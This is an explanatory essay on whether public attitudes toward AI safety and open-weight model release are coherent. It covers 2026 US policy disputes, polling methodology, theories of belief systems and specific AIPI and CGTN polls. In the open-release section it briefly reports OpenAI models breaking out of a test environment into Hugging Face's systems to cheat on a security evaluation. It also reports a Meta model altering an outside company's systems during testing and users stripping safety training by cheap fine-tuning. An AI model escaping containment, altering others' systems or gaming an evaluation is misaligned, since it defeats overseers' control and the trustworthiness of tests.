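# Are public attitudes toward AI safety and open model release coherent?

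## Open release and the apparent contradiction in public opinion

Most Americans tell pollsters that they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do more harm than good in their daily lives, want safety rules for it, and do not trust the people who run AI companies. Many of them use it anyway. Developers can keep a new model on their own computers and sell access, or they can publish it so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Publishing it, known as open release, takes some control away from the companies that people distrust, but it also means that nobody can recall the model, which is a drawback for people who fear the technology. It is unclear which option a worried and distrustful public should prefer, or whether its views are coherent.

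### From closed models to open source

An AI model like those behind chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. Developers set the weights through training, an expensive process in which computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, distinguishes the weights from the training data and the code. A developer can publish any one of these and hold back the others.

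A developer can let nobody outside the company use a model. More often, it offers hosted access, where people use the model through an app or their own software, but the weights (the numbers that make up the model) stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls. In both cases the model is closed. With open weights, the developer posts the weights for download, and users run the model on machines they own or rent. Open source in the strict sense adds the code and training data, under a licence that lets people reuse and redistribute all of it. A draft statute by Dean Ball, who by July 2026 was head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, also treats hosted access, open-weights release and open-source release as separate modes of distribution.

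Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and code. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without these. The weights still matter most for safety, because anyone who has them can change the model. Open release therefore means, at a minimum, releasing the weights.

The developer of a closed model can filter requests, close an abuser's account, repair a fault or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No company or government could switch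 off a model whose weights thousands of people have already copied.

Release also weakens the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by a US Commerce Department agency, cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200 without harming its performance. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of such altered models are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. People also trick closed models with cleverly worded prompts, but NTIA notes that a host can counter these in ways that do not work reliably on a downloaded copy. Licences offer little help. Meta's licence prohibited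 military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

### The case for openness and the case against it

Supporters of open release start from competition. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July from a group of companies, argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying to train their own, and that the resulting competition lowers prices. It also argues that customers can keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, that outside researchers can find flaws a model's maker missed or concealed, and that relying on a few closed models concentrates the risk of failure. An incident that same month gave the argument some support. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in order to cheat on a security evaluation. When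 Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Opponents of open release worry first about misuse. NTIA singled out two dangers, that open models could help non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that they could automate hacking. In 2024 it considered the added risk from open weights uncertain. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Uren reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. With that gap, a hacking ability that a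 closed model shows in July could be available to anyone, without safeguards, by the following winter. Developers cannot recall a released model, so they must get the decision right in advance, but they have no common test for doing so. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its staff deliberately trained them on malicious tasks to see how dangerous they could become. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without a comparable evaluation.

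Both camps have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips and gains whenever more people run their own models, as Zhou (2026) observes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Companies that sell hosted access lose customers to free alternatives. Ball has argued that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models, a claim that Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects as a misreading of how markets create value. Some companies do not fit clearly into either camp. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's 25 original signatories, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. The much longer list in a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Support for openness also comes from outside the industry. An article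 in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and public-interest groups will never have the money to build a leading model, and that they will build on Chinese models if American developers stop publishing weights.

### The policy dispute in 2026

That last worry drove the argument in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that two independent rankings placed second and third in the world, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The Chinese government was reportedly considering export limits of its own. The July letter was in part a reply to the US government, and its signatories asked officials not to restrict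 open models or confuse ordinary distillation with theft. Zhou found that, by mid-October, the administration had neither sanctioned the Chinese developers nor banned their models from general commercial use.

A second dispute concerned safety testing. After an executive order in June, the White House drew up a voluntary scheme under which companies submit their most capable models for government review before release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the scheme was voluntary in name only, since the government had just shown with Anthropic what it could do to a company. In August three people familiar with the plan told reporters that it would not cover open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost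 'open' models*). Accounts of the exemption differ. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described it as covering models made by US companies. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, drawing on US press reports, added that an exempt model might still face review if its abilities increased sharply (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

MacCarthy (2026) argued in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that publishing weights is a business decision and does not make a model safer. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although its closed predecessor had reached an outside company's systems during testing and altered them. The usual objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answered that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, which is true, but did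 not address the countermeasures that only a host can apply. MacCarthy's argument about enforcement is stronger. Most people get open models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud servers, and US law can reach both. A ban would not erase existing copies, but it could keep a dangerous model out of ordinary use.

It is unclear whether the exemption still stands. The framework remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish. Later commitments and proposals also bear on open models. At the end of September, several companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and independent audits (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). By early December, Congress had three bills before it that would let the government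 block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law. For open-weight models, this power would be most useful before the weights are published.

US policy toward Chinese models hardened over the autumn. A bill reported in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Another, introduced in October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon. In November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported. That month the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that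 found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy. Its recommendations open under the heading "Build the American Alternative". Much of Washington's quarrel is about whose open models Americans use. Whether anyone should publish powerful models at all is a separate question, and poll answers to one should not be treated as answers to the other.

### How to read a poll

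A pollster questions a sample, usually one or two thousand people, to estimate what a larger population thinks. The margin of error is the range within which chance alone could have moved the result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give some answer, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

In a poll of 1,000 people split about evenly, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so a result of 52 to 48 does not establish which side leads. For a subgroup of 250 people, the margin is about 6 points. A change between two polls of 1,000 people each has to exceed roughly 4.4 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

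Real margins of error are wider because pollsters weight their data. They count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, which makes the estimates less precise. The margin also excludes all errors that don't come from chance, such as those caused by a loaded question or by a sample that differs from the public in ways nobody measured.

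Much therefore depends on how respondents were recruited. Many surveys draw on panels, standing groups of people who have agreed to answer questions regularly. For a probability panel, recruiters pick addresses or telephone numbers at random, so nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, often recruited online for small rewards, and the pollster relies on weighting to make them resemble the population. Opt-in surveys are cheaper and can be accurate, but any margin of error quoted for them assumes that the weighting has worked. Opt-in surveys about AI need particular care because people who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling.

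The most useful document a pollster publishes is usually the topline, which gives the exact wording of each question, in the order asked, with the percentages for the whole sample. It shows which answers people could choose, whether "not sure" was one of them, and what they had read just before answering, while a press release may quote only a single number. It also helps to know who paid for a poll, since sponsors with a stake in open release have commissioned much of the polling on it.

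### The puzzle

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The two answers suggest opposite views of open release. Support for guardrails favors closed models, because a regulator can order a company to change or withdraw a model that it hosts. But a closed model leaves the guardrails under the control of leaders most people distrust, and outsiders must largely take their word for how well the guardrails work, which is a reason to favor open models. People who rely on AI also have reason to want it cheap and dependable, whatever they think of its makers. A regulator might ease the conflict if the public trusted it.

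There are three possible explanations for the apparent contradiction. The simplest is confusion. Few people have had reason to think about model weights, and those who first encounter the subject in a survey may not notice that their answers conflict. Another is that people have different dangers in mind. Someone who fears a terrorist with a downloaded model and someone who fears a few companies with unchecked power can both report being very worried about AI and still want opposite policies on release. The third is distrust of developers. A person who thinks AI companies are careless or self-interested may not want them to decide alone whether to keep a model closed or publish it, and could consistently ask for rules on both.

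Each explanation implies a different pattern in the data. If people are confused, their answers should shift with small changes in wording and settle once they learn more. If they have different dangers in mind, their views on open release should depend on which harm they fear most. If distrust explains the apparent contradiction, support for outside control should be strongest among those who trust the companies least, whichever kind of release the question describes.

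## What it would mean for public attitudes to be coherent

Calling public attitudes incoherent can mean at least four things: that people's answers contradict each other, change from month to month, shift with trivial changes in wording, or have no reasons behind them. The attitudes of a person or a public can be incoherent in one of these senses but not the others.

### Four demands

The most basic requirement for coherence is consistency. A person's answers are consistent if they can all be true, or if some policy could satisfy them all. It is inconsistent to want every powerful model kept closed and also want everybody to be free to download the best ones. A person can consistently distrust AI companies and want safety rules for them, since distrust is a good reason for rules.

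Stability requires that a person give the same answer to the same question in March and in September, provided that nothing relevant has changed. Someone who turns against open release after hackers use a downloaded model to shut down a hospital has changed position for a reason, so the shift does not count as instability.

Answers should also stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes, but it can be hard to decide which wording is irrelevant. Whether the government should "forbid" something or "not allow" it is the same question, so a gap between the two results is a framing effect. Replacing "open-weight model" with "a model that anyone can download and alter" is a relevant change, because many respondents would not otherwise know what the policy does.

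The last test is whether people's answers rest on reasons. People can repeat the same consistent opinions for decades because their party or friends hold them, and so pass the other three tests without having thought about the subject.

### Unstable answers and what lies behind them

The modern argument over whether the public meets these demands starts with Converse (1964), *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, which described beliefs as constrained when knowing one helps to predict the others. A person who opposes expanding Social Security, for example, probably also opposes steeply progressive taxes. In a few cases the constraint is logical. For example, a government cannot spend more, collect less and improve its budget balance all at once. Yet Americans who favored more welfare services tended to be the most insistent on lower taxes, even if that meant putting off important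 things.

Converse thought that people notice a contradiction only when they think about the conflicting ideas together, which most people rarely have reason to do. An experiment by the psychologist William McGuire supported this. He scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students without pointing out the links. When the students filled it in again a week later, their answers were noticeably more consistent.

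The evidence on stability was more damaging. Researchers interviewed the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their position. People also didn't seem to be changing their minds gradually. If they had been, their second answers should have predicted their third better than their first answers did, because less time had passed, but both predicted the third equally well.

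Converse inferred that on any issue the public divides into a core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answer more or less at random. If a share *s* holds fixed opinions and everyone else flips a coin, the share taking the same side twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2.

Setting this equal to 13 in 20 gives *s* = 0.3, so about three people in ten would hold a real opinion on a typical question. The model fitted almost perfectly for only one question, on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, and somewhat less well for the others. Such random answers are called non-attitudes. Converse called the people who hold opinions on a controversy its issue public, and found that people who had raised a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers. The issue public for open release is probably small, though only polls that test for non-attitudes can show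 how small.

People can have reasons for their survey answers even when those answers are unstable. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations, or reasons to favor one side or the other, on most issues. In their account, people answer a question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, and recent events and earlier questions affect which ones do. Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, published the same year, made this part of a larger theory in which political leaders, through the news media, strongly influence which ideas come to mind most readily.

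Zaller and Feldman drew on a 1987 study that asked people policy questions and what those questions brought to mind. In May one respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because the schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention the schools. Between 36 and 48 percent of respondents, depending on the issue, showed some ambivalence when describing what had just gone through their minds. The figure was about 75 percent among those whom interviewers prompted to consider both sides before answering. Nearly everyone in this second group had at least one relevant thing to say, which is evidence against the idea that most people are guessing.

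The theory also explains why the order of questions matters. In a Cold War experiment, 37 percent of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, but the figure was 73 percent among those first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The earlier question had brought fairness to mind. The theory's prediction that people give steadier answers when they stop to think failed in the 1987 study. The less politically aware gave less stable answers after being prompted to think, and the most aware did not clearly gain. A flaw in the comparison may account for some of this, but it is still unsafe to assume that a moment's reflection in an interview brings out a truer opinion, though hours of balanced discussion might.

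Consistent answers don't prove that people reasoned their way to them. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) examined the best-informed quarter of voters in a 2008 survey. Of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich, 84 percent wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27 percent of the rest, though no obvious logic connects the two issues. Zaller suspected that people adopt such combinations of views from party leaders, but granted that independent reasoning could produce the same figures. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) found that reminding people of ideological norms before asking about policy made their answers more ideologically consistent. It also found that a fair number of people with ideologically inconsistent views knew about the inconsistency and apparently held those views for pragmatic reasons.

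If reasons tied people's opinions together, changing one opinion should change the others. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested this with experiments on the public and on political elites. Changing one attitude did not necessarily change related ones, even among people whose opinions usually went together. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, reports that researchers often look for linked change, rarely find it and mostly leave their attempts unpublished. If the same holds for AI, persuading people to distrust AI companies may not change their views on open release.

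### A steady public made up of unsteady people

Overall public opinion can stay stable while individuals change their minds. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) examined 1,128 American survey questions that pollsters had repeated word for word from 1935 onward. On 58 percent of them, opinion moved by less than 6 points, which is about the change needed to rule out sampling error. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal fluctuations, meaning significant swings in opposite directions within a few years, only 18 percent showed any. In their 1992 book, *The Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro argued that collective opinion reflects stable values and responds to new events and information.

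Simple arithmetic explains part of this steadiness. Suppose that 30 percent of people hold fixed opinions on a policy and that 80 percent of those favor it, while everyone else flips a coin. A poll will find

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

in favor, and repeated polls will keep finding about 59 percent however many individuals switch sides in between. The coin-flippers pull the result toward 50 percent but cannot reverse it. Page and Shapiro add that coin-flipping alone would produce even splits, while real results are often lopsided and form sensible patterns across related questions.

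Random answers cancel out only if nothing pushes everybody the same way. Question order moved opinion on communist reporters by 36 points, and averaging could not remove the effect because everyone in the group had heard the same earlier question. Page and Shapiro found that experts and commentators on television strongly influenced opinion, and they feared that the information reaching the public was systematically biased. A poll on open model release that begins with a paragraph about biological weapons would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

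### Consistent people and contradictory majorities

Even if people's opinions never change, the public as a whole can contradict itself. Suppose there are only three ways to handle powerful AI: company control, government control, or open release. A third of people want open release because they think neither companies nor the government should have such control. Another third want only government control, and the remaining third want only company control. Two-thirds of the public then reject each option, even though one of the three must be chosen.

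| Share of the public | Company control | Government control | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | No | No | Yes |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| Majority view | No, by two to one | No, by two to one | No, by two to one |

Each person here is coherent, and may also have stable views and good reasons for them. But the public is not collectively coherent, because two thirds of it rejects each of the three options, and if there are no others, no policy can satisfy all three majorities.

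This gives a poll's sponsor a good deal of freedom. An advocate of open models can truthfully report that two thirds of people oppose company control of powerful AI, and a company that sells access to a closed model can truthfully report that two thirds oppose open release. Forcing people to choose between two options at a time does not settle the matter. Suppose the openness group's second choice is government control, the government group's is company control, and the company group's is openness. Then openness beats government control, government control beats company control, and company control beats openness, each by two to one, so the winner depends on which pair the pollster offers.

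*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes the general problem, which it calls the discursive dilemma. One of its examples, from legal scholarship, is a court of three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach. Another sees a breach but thinks the contract was invalid. The third accepts both points and so finds the defendant liable. A majority therefore believes that the contract was valid, a majority believes that there was a breach, and a majority believes that the defendant is not liable.

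The three thirds' votes on AI have the same structure. One premise is that companies should not control powerful AI, the other is that the government should not, and the conclusion is that it should be open. Two thirds accept each premise, but two thirds reject the conclusion. A court can vote on the premises and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly, and here the two methods give opposite results. Likewise, an analyst who asks only about the premises will infer that the public wants open release, while one who asks about it directly will find opposition.

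List and Pettit proved that no method of combining judgments can share certain basic features of majority voting and also guarantee consistent results for every pattern of individual views, so a group that always follows the majority can contradict itself. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that majorities are nevertheless consistent if people can be placed in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. People who differed only in how much they worried about AI might form such a line. The three thirds cannot, because whichever group is in the middle accepts an option that the groups on both sides reject. So when consistent people produce contradictory majorities, they must differ in more than one respect, as they would if they had different dangers in mind.

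The contradiction in the table also depends on limiting the choice to three options. If nobody built powerful AI, all three majorities would get what they asked for. A mixed arrangement, such as company control under an independent inspector, might appeal to people from several groups. Page and Shapiro believe that majority preferences usually fit together as one sensible person's would, but they admit that this is hard to show with numbers, and the mathematics does not guarantee it.

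### What headline figures can prove

A headline figure gives the share of people who hold one view, and it takes further information to find out how many hold two views at once. If shares *p* and *q* of the same sample hold two views, the share holding both lies between

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

The upper limit holds because people who hold both views cannot outnumber those who hold the less common one. The lower limit holds because the share holding at least one of the views is *p* + *q* minus the overlap, and that share cannot exceed the whole sample.

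Suppose 60 percent of respondents want every powerful model kept closed and 45 percent want everyone to be free to download powerful models. These views conflict, and at least 5 percent of respondents must hold both. If the figures were 55 and 40 percent, the minimum would be zero, and the poll would not show that anyone was inconsistent. Inconsistency is harder to show when it takes three views to make a contradiction, because the guaranteed overlap is then only *p* + *q* + *r* − 2. Polls could find 60 percent support for more spending, for lower taxes and for a better budget balance without a single respondent wanting all three. In the example of the three thirds, the shares add up to exactly 2, and nobody rejects every option.

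The Quinnipiac figures, 91 percent for safety guardrails and 74 percent who distrust the leaders of AI companies, show the limits of such inferences. Between 65 and 74 percent of the sample must hold both views, but these contradict each other only when combined with further beliefs about release, which those two questions did not cover. If 60 percent also believed that guardrails work only on closed models, the share guaranteed to hold all three views would be 25 percent. If 60 percent also believed that closed models leave distrusted leaders in charge, the share guaranteed to hold all four would be zero.

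Sampling error makes these limits less exact, and comparing polls that used different wording or ran in different months makes them less reliable still. A pollster with the individual responses can instead count the people who gave both answers, but press releases seldom include that count.

### Preferences that depend on other decisions

Some people's answers look inconsistent because their preferences are conditional. A person may want models closed if someone supervises the companies and open if no one does. Political scientists call such preferences nonseparable, because the person's view on one issue depends on how another turns out. When asked about release alone, this person has to guess about supervision. They may answer "closed" after Congress passes a strict law and "open" after a court strikes it down, though their preference hasn't changed.

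Conditional preferences can also explain why question order matters. An earlier question about a new regulator may lead respondents to assume that one will exist. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy 2001) reports two survey experiments in which nonseparable preferences explained the effects of question order, while political knowledge, party and ideology did not. Zaller and Feldman argue that an earlier question brings a reason to mind, whereas in Lacy's account it can change what people assume about the rest of the policy. Under either account, answers that change with question order are weak evidence of ignorance.

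Conditional preferences make separate votes on linked issues risky. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) showed that majority votes taken issue by issue can select a combination that every voter likes less than every alternative. If the three thirds held separate referendums on company control, government control and open release, for example, all three would fail. Nobody could then run powerful AI, which each group might like even less than the options it had voted against. Lacy and Niou found that voting on the issues in sequence prevents the worst of these results. A pollster can do something similar by stating the condition, for instance by asking people whether models should be closed if an independent agency inspected every AI company.

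An analyst who can invent hidden conditions after seeing the survey results can make almost any pair of answers consistent. But the explanation can be tested by stating the condition in the question. If respondents really have it in mind, stating it should settle their answers, and stating the opposite should reverse them.

### Whether an incoherent public has views worth heeding

Officials might conclude from Converse's findings that they can ignore public opinion on a technical subject such as model release. If people's answers conflict, any policy will contradict some of those answers, so they seem to offer no guidance. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of incoherence in the poll results.

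The argument is strongest against random answers, which carry no information about what a person wants. But people with no opinion on one question can have firm opinions on others. Converse found that party loyalties were far steadier than views on policy, and that people with no settled view on one controversy often had one on another. Someone who has never heard of model weights may still be sure that a company should pay for the harm its products cause.

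The argument is much weaker against people with mixed feelings. Zaller and Feldman cite the political scientist V. O. Key, who thought that Americans who wanted both lower taxes and more welfare sincerely wanted both. Each wish served their interests, and the difficulty fell to the officials who had to write a budget. Officials can learn from such opinions that people will mind losing either, but not which to give up. People who want AI to be both cheap and tightly controlled may be in the same position.

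The argument fails against contradictory majorities, because no individual has made a mistake. The discursive dilemma can arise in courts, promotion committees and political parties, and few people would call a court's opinions worthless because its majorities can conflict. Any policy a government chose for the three thirds would override two thirds of the public on that option, but the government could still learn what each group objects to and design a policy that meets some of those objections.

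Polls can also miss opinions that matter later. Zaller recalls that in 1963 President Kennedy believed voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls didn't show that they cared so deeply. Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Vague answers about AI today are therefore poor evidence that the public would stay indifferent after a serious accident.

The argument does show that we shouldn't treat a single percentage as an instruction. For Zaller and Feldman, 55 percent approval means that 55 percent of people lean toward approval on balance, given the considerations they have in mind when an interviewer asks, and many of them may have strong reservations. The same would apply to a 55 to 45 result on open release, which a campaign could reverse by bringing other considerations to mind.

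## What people say when asked about open release

Pollsters have seldom asked the public directly about open release. In the clearest result, a September 2023 survey of American voters, opponents outnumbered supporters two to one. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI policy, paid for that survey and for two 2024 polls that touched on the subject. Newer polls mostly ask about related matters, such as safety reviews or the power of large technology companies.

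### The September 2023 poll

YouGov, a polling company, questioned 1,118 voters online for AIPI from 2 to 6 September 2023. AIPI's press release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, reports that 47 percent opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23 percent supported it. The press release does not give the question's wording or break down the other 30 percent, who were presumably unsure.

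Chance cannot explain a gap this wide. When shares *p* and *q* of the same sample of *n* people choose two different answers, the 95 percent margin on the gap between them is

1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*),

which here comes to 4.7 points on a gap of 24. This assumes a random sample, and YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, so the true uncertainty is larger. Guessing cannot explain the gap either. Guesses cancel out, so the 24 points must come from people who really leaned one way. Even if every supporter was guessing, about 24 percent of voters leaned against open-sourcing. Guessers could account for as much as 46 percent of the sample, however, and a question that nudged everyone in the same direction could have produced the gap without any settled opinions at all.

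In a note to the press release, AIPI acknowledged that open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights, and that most respondents would probably not know what weights were. It therefore "chose to simplify the question slightly", accepting "a slight cost of technical precision". Simplifying was reasonable, since people guess more when a question is full of unfamiliar terms. But the weights allow a stranger to run a model and strip out its safeguards, so the loss of precision may not have been slight.

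In the same survey, 71 percent of voters said that AI's potential risks outweigh its benefits and that society should err on the side of caution. The other 29 percent thought that too much caution would reduce the benefits. By the overlap rule in the previous section, at least

71 + 47 − 100 = 18 percent

of voters both put the risks first and opposed open-sourcing, and at most 23 percent could have put the risks first and favored it. The true figure for this second group could be anywhere from zero to 23. A further calculation shows how loosely worry and opposition fit together. Since 71 percent put the risks first and only 47 percent opposed open-sourcing, at least 24 percent of voters put the risks first without opposing it. Some of them may have been unsure what it was. Others may have feared a few powerful companies more than they feared strangers with a downloaded model, which would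 make their answers entirely consistent.

Six days later, AIPI published more results from the survey in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. In these results, 65 percent of voters prioritized keeping AI away from bad actors, and 22 percent prioritized providing its benefits to everyone. The second group is about as large as the 23 percent who supported open-sourcing, but the two need not overlap, because a voter could want everyone to benefit from AI through a free chatbot on a company's servers and still oppose open release.

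The second press release describes a need for an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI and says that AIPI hopes to pressure lawmakers into acting. These aims are no reason to think YouGov miscounted the answers, but AIPI chose the topics, wording and headlines. Daniel Colson, its executive director, called it "crystal clear" that the public was wary of powerful models being available to anyone, but 53 percent of the sample had not said they opposed open-sourcing.

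### The June and July 2024 polls

AIPI polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024 and shared the results with TIME, which reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI but gave no percentage for that claim. The closest published figure was about the pace of development. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, to moving as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. A supporter of open release could also choose the careful approach if they believed open models gave terrorists little they did not already have. Because the alternative was speed, the answers can't distinguish supporters of open release from opponents.

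The July poll came closer to asking about open release. Donald Trump had just chosen JD Vance as his running mate, and Vance had defended open-source AI as a protection against political bias in large companies' models. *What voters want on AI from Trump*, a Politico newsletter (Robertson, 2024), reports that AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people online about positions Trump and his allies had taken. Asked whether a second Trump administration should prioritize keeping the United States ahead of China or keeping Americans safe from AI, respondents chose safety by 15 points. AIPI then asked them to choose between secure models, as a defence against Chinese rivals, and less secure ones that could preserve free speech. They chose the secure models by 43 points.

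Respondents favored safety over competition with China by 15 points, and competition with China over free speech by 43. These results are consistent, since the same people could rank safety first, competition with China second and free speech third. A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the second question, which attached the word "secure" to the China option and "less secure" to the free speech option. Anyone who wanted secure models had a reason to pick the China option without thinking about China. Respondents could not choose a model that was both open and secure, which is what supporters of openness say they offer. Robertson concluded that few people share the free speech argument for open-source AI, but the 43-point margin supports that conclusion only for people who accept that openness makes models less secure.

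Only 31 percent of Trump voters agreed with Vance that open source was an answer to political bias in AI. Without the share who disagreed, it is hard to say how unpopular the idea was. On another question in the same poll, about easing rules on power generation for AI, 33 percent of Trump voters agreed, 37 percent disagreed and 30 percent were unsure. If answers on open source split similarly, slightly more Trump voters disagreed with Vance than agreed, and many were unsure. Yet AIPI's 2023 survey had found that almost three times as many voters thought AI models leaned liberal as thought they leaned conservative. Many people who saw political bias in AI apparently did not see open release as the remedy, or did not know what open release was.

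Americans' views on open models differed little by party in 2024. On the question of safety versus China, 48 percent of both Trump's and Biden's voters put safety first. The two groups differed modestly on free speech, mostly because more Democrats were unsure.

### Ninety percent for openness

Two years later a much larger group appeared to hold the opposite view. In late July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-source models (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN responded with an online vote that drew 4,717 internet users within 24 hours, according to *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), a German-language article on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn. About 90 percent agreed that AI models develop quickly only through open use, and about the same share agreed that talk of a threat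 from Chinese models was an American attempt to keep absolute control over AI. Smaller majorities, of 82 to 84 percent, agreed that restricting open models in the name of security harms AI as a whole and worried that the United States was turning protectionist.

These percentages measure very little, because the participants chose themselves. CGTN put the vote on its English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms, so the voters were people who already followed a Chinese state broadcaster in one of those languages and cared enough to click. If visitors to such a site split evenly on a statement, but those who agree are nine times as likely to vote, the result will be 90 percent in favor. If only 30 percent of visitors agree, the same result requires supporters to be 21 times as likely to vote, which is less plausible but still possible when a broadcaster is appealing to its own audience.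 The usual formula would give 4,717 people a margin of error of less than one point, but that margin doesn't account for self-selection, and a larger self-selected group would have the same bias.

The statements were also slanted. One asked participants to agree that international rules should settle intellectual property disputes "instead of" constant unilateral sanctions, which left no option for people who wanted both. The statement about openness described models that improve because many people use them and send feedback. Closed chatbots with hundreds of millions of users improve that way too, so even sincere agreement from 90 percent of participants would not have been an endorsement of publishing weights.

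CGTN and AIPI both had a policy to promote, but AIPI's numbers deserve more trust. YouGov, which ran AIPI's poll, chose whom to invite, weighted the answers and let people decline to take a side. CGTN's article mentions no weighting and no attempt to reach people outside CGTN's existing audience.

### Polls that come near the question

American polls in 2025 and 2026 covered AI regulation in detail, but several of the most relevant did not ask about open release. AIPI dropped its direct question on open release from at least two of its later surveys. In January 2025, AIPI asked 1,228 people whether exporting powerful models to potential adversaries should be illegal, and the arguments it listed against a ban included the difficulty of enforcing one "without threatening open source AI models". After reading these, 63 percent still favored a ban and 15 percent opposed it. Publishing a model's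 weights makes it available in every country at once, so a strictly enforced ban on exporting powerful models would also end their open release. Probably few respondents worked this out from half a sentence near the end of a list of objections.

AIPI has repeatedly asked people to choose between keeping AI from dangerous hands and spreading its benefits. The wording has changed each time.

| Survey | Keeping AI out of the wrong hands | Spreading or developing AI | Neither |
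|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, September 2023 | 65% (from "bad actors") | 22% (benefits "to everyone") | 13% |
| AIPI, January 2025 | 52% (from "America's enemies") | 27% (freedom for developers, benefits to the public) | 21% |
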